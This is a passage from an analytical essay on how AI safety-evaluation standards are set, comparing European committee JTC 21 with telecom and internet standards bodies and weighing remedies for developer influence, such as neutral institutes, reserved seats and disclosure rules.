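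### Fixed limits that nobody can agree on

With a fixed pass mark, each developer can see whether its model fails. Members who cannot agree on a pass mark can grade models against a reference, allow several methods, or require each company to set and document its own limit. AILuminate grades mostly against a reference. The first standard under the AI Act concerns management, and CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), JTC 21 found consensus particularly difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Hennessy and Mügge consider how much leftover bias is acceptable in an algorithm to be an ethical question beyond a standards body's technical expertise.

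3GPP does agree on numbers, however. Its GSM radio group averaged the companies' proposals when it could not settle an argument, because radio equipment has to meet a specific tolerance. A company can sell a hiring tool without any agreed limit on bias, so the committee has less need to set one.

Members may also avoid setting numerical limits because nobody yet knows the right ones. A researcher could tell ignorance from conflict by checking whether committees still leave the limit open for measures that engineers already consider reliable.

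The Commission's review pushes towards firmer requirements. Its checklist calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements on the product instead of on the company's competence or resources. If JTC 21's standard on bias sets fixed limits over developers' objections, the prediction will have failed where it should be most reliable. AILuminate's top grade, which has a fixed threshold, is already a partial exception.

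### Higher stakes and slower agreement

Firms hold out longer when winning is worth more to them. The AI Act adds a motive that the IETF's participants did not have. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules when the standards were late, so a company that wants more time before those rules apply has a reason to prolong JTC 21's work, whichever design it prefers. The Commission had not asked JTC 21 for standards on the Act's duty to disclose that people are dealing with an AI system, and according to Mills that duty took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

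JTC 21's missed deadlines fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. Adam Leon Smith lists the complexity of the subject, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the committee's unusual size and diversity, and legal requirements that no international standard had covered. All of these would slow the work even if no company had money at stake.

Simcoe's method could help separate the causes of delay. Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 JTC 21 standards that were published or in development in November 2025, of which 31 were meant to give companies legal cover under the Act. The other nine go through the same committee without that effect. If they take just as long, adjusted for length and novelty, legal stakes are probably not the cause. But nine is a small sample, and some may be quick because they adopt an existing international text.

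Members fought over the quality management standard but still finished it first, which does not fit the prediction well. The Commission's ruling may have ended the dispute early, or members may find it easier to agree on procedures than on limits.

### Going elsewhere

A developer can easily ignore a voluntary test, and can often find another one. The ITU's report describes the adoption of formal AI standards as "the exception rather than the rule". It describes companies facing a patchwork of faster, unofficial industry frameworks, and warns of forum shopping. Low adoption is weak evidence that companies dislike the standards, since many may be waiting for them to settle. Meta showed clearer opposition in July 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which most other large developers signed.

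Some participants also wanted to slow one body in favor of another. In *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports calls to pause the European work until its relationship with SC 42's international standards was clear. Companies that sell the same system in many countries have a good practical reason to want one set of rules. A pause would also have left the international texts as the only ones available.

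A developer that customers distrust may choose a body with a harder test rather than move to a more lenient one. In Lerner and Tirole's model, a sponsor with a doubtful product needs a strict endorsement to persuade anyone.

The prediction would be doubtful if developers that received poor grades on AILuminate kept submitting new models and publishing the results when no law or customer required it. A researcher testing this would also have to count the developers that never submitted a model, because otherwise the sample would include only those with the least reason to fear a poor grade.

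### Chairs behind closed doors

People need to know what members said to challenge a chair's reading of consensus. In the dispute over pure ML-KEM, anyone could compare the mailing list messages with the chairs' conclusion. Members of JTC 21 can challenge a convenor, but the public cannot, and a national body voting on the draft depends on its own delegates' account of the discussion.

According to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), several of the key people involved opposed having a small group take over JTC 21's late drafts in October 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the group less accountable. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the public-interest organisations first.

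This prediction is hard to support or refute because the files are closed. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, so if convenors have as much power as the prediction implies, small firms should have done better there than elsewhere, but only someone with the minutes can check. Access on confidential terms is possible, since the European Ombudsman inspected documents that the standards bodies had supplied. If a researcher with such access found that convenors nearly always followed the agreement visible in the minutes, the confidentiality of the meetings would matter less than critics suppose.

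### How safety tests differ from network standards

These predictions come mostly from standards that make products work together, and safety evaluation differs from these standards in at least four ways. In the table, "stronger" means a difference makes the prediction more likely to hold.

| Prediction | A weak test may go unnoticed | Members are the parties tested | Law gives the result force | A neutral body decides |
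|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of drafts and data shape the text | Stronger | Stronger | Either way | Weaker |
| Pass marks become grades, options or processes | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker, if reviewers insist on limits | Weaker |
| Agreement slows as stakes rise | Either way | Weaker among developers alone, stronger in mixed groups | Stronger | Weaker |
| Developers leave or do not adopt | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
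| Chairs and editors matter most where minutes are closed | Stronger | Stronger | Either way | Power moves to the body's staff |

Flaws in AI safety evaluation guidance are harder to notice than flaws in a radio standard. If two manufacturers read a radio standard differently, their products fail to connect and engineers look for the reason. But a model still works when a safety test misses a dangerous behavior, and the fault may not appear until somebody is harmed. Running the product doesn't reveal a biased draft or an editor's careless wording, so the people who wrote them keep more influence. A vague text may pass quickly because it breaks nothing, while a strict one may take years because no product release depends on it.

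Security protocols are a closer comparison, since a web page loads just as well without encryption. Bucknall and colleagues note that DNSSEC, which protects the Internet's directory of names against forgery, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption rates.

The game from the first section shows why developers are less likely to adopt a shared safety test. Suppose two developers, Firm 1 and Firm 2, each still gain 2 from using their own test, but sharing a test is worth only 1 instead of 3 because their products work without it. If both use Firm 1's test, Firm 1 gets 3 and Firm 2 gets 1. If each uses its own, both get 2, so Firm 2 keeps its own test.

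Suppose a regulator gives legal cover worth 2 to anyone who uses the approved test. If it approves Firm 1's test and both firms use it, Firm 1 gets 5 and Firm 2 gets 3. Firm 2 would get only 2 by keeping its own test, so it adopts the approved one. Legal force therefore makes refusal less likely, but it makes delay more likely because the firms now have a reason to fight over whose test the regulator approves.

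It also gives companies more reason to send drafters, while the Commission's review limits what those drafters can get through. The review can also correct a convenor or an editor, but only when a decision conflicts with the law, not when it is the worse of two lawful options.

In a network standard, a firm that prefers technology B has a motive to find the flaws in technology A. Developers who would all benefit from a lenient safety test have less reason to look for its flaws, so a body made up only of developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, may agree quickly with no objections on record. JTC 21 includes consumer groups and trade unions that do object, and its slowness is partly a result of that scrutiny. Developers' interests are not identical, however, because one with an unusually safe model gains from a strict test that its rivals fail.

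Farrell and Simcoe suggested giving neutral participants the votes to break a deadlock, and government AI safety institutes are candidates for that role. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that they combine technical staff with public authority and can bring the interested parties together. They could also supply their own drafts and test data, which would make the committee less dependent on developers.

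Fort compares three groupings of countries. The eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, including the United States, Britain and the EU, would have the expertise and could act quickly, but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A worldwide group modelled on SC 42 would have more legitimacy but less expertise, and would act more slowly. A group built around the United States and China would fall between the two in speed and legitimacy. Fort would have the first group set safety thresholds because its members have similar attitudes to risk. A neutral body could therefore produce the fixed limits that consortia avoid, but perhaps only for countries that already agree.

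An institute such as CAISI also has limited neutrality because it answers to its government. It can test any publicly available model, but it normally needs the developer's cooperation to examine one before release. A company that hires an outside evaluator to test its models can also replace that evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason not to disappoint the company.

### The case for developer influence

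Developers know things that outsiders can learn only slowly, such as how their models were trained, where the models fail and which tests the models have already seen. The European Commission argued in its reply to the Ombudsman that turning the law into technical specifications requires industry's expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Tests protect people only if developers adopt them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that formal standards bodies may lose to faster industry-led efforts, as they did with OSI.

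Bucknall and colleagues study the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to let AI agents use outside tools. Within 15 months, MCP had tens of thousands of servers, the programs that offer these tools. The researchers accept that concentrated control might help security, because a few people could impose a protective feature.

In April 2026, for example, the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed certain start-up commands to the operating system without checking them. An attacker who could alter a program's settings could therefore run any code. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes settings are trustworthy, so each application's developers must provide the safeguards. This follows from the protocol's design, but one of the proposed fixes would also have stopped every existing server started this way from running until its author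 did extra work. The people deciding whether this was a flaw were also responsible for keeping a growing system running.

Developers' expertise is a stronger reason to follow their advice on what to measure and how than on how much failure is acceptable, because knowing a model well does not settle how much risk the public should accept. Developers would like a test that every model already passes, for example, but it would not protect anyone.

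### Remedies proposed and tried

The EU already pays for public-interest groups to take part in standards work. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), consumer, trade union and small-business organisations were among about 200 registered participants at JTC 21's Copenhagen plenary in November 2025. International committees are harder to enter. Hennessy and Mügge cite an EU forum's finding that some ISO and IEC committees had refused liaison status to the European groups for trade unions, small firms and the environment. That status would have let them contribute. A text that starts in SC 42 may therefore reach Europe before these groups have seen it. If drafting matters more than votes, a grant for an editor or a set of test data would do more than a grant for one more delegate.

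For the same reason, caps on a company's votes are unlikely to change much. 3GPP's cap does not limit how much text a corporate group submits. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has looked after MCP since December 2025, instead caps the number of top-tier members at eight. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The same eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have held these places since the launch.

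Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the IETF, where 20 eligible participants can petition for a randomly selected committee that can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority. They also point to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a sister organisation that reserves an advisory body for companies that use its technology but do not sell it. An equivalent for safety tests might reserve seats for hospitals and employers that buy AI systems, since they would suffer from a weak test but would not be graded by it.

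Published votes would reveal less in Europe than in an American committee where companies vote under their own names. National bodies cast the votes on JTC 21's standards, so a published ballot would show Germany's position but not which companies had shaped it. Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to publish experts' affiliations and consultants' clients would help more. The Commission replied that somebody would first have to assess how such disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

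Another remedy is to balance leaders by interest, rather than by region as 3GPP does. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum advises on the law and does not write standards, but a standards committee could choose its leaders the same way.

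Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, propose moving the most contested subjects out of the standards bodies. Under their "twin track", described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the standards bodies would keep work on interoperability and minimum health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications where the public's interests conflict with the provider's, or where the subject is politically disputed. This division fits the evidence that consortia handle compatibility better than questions of value. It would also make the Commission the main target of lobbying, and somebody would have to decide which track each standard belongs on. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria for that decision.

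The Commission's reform proposal of October 2026 would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. According to The Brussels Times, it would also let other standards organisations contribute and allow companies to rely on interim outputs. Involving more organisations could break a deadlock in one committee, but it would also give a dissatisfied company more places to submit its proposed text.

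Changing how a committee works does not make anyone use its test. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual spread of encrypted web traffic to free, simple certificates, browsers that warned users about insecure sites, and a US requirement that federal websites support encryption. They suggest similar measures for AI agents, including free automated scanning of tools and warnings when an agent connects to an uncertified tool. For safety tests, a large buyer could require published results before it signs a contract, though this would spread a weak test as effectively as a good one.
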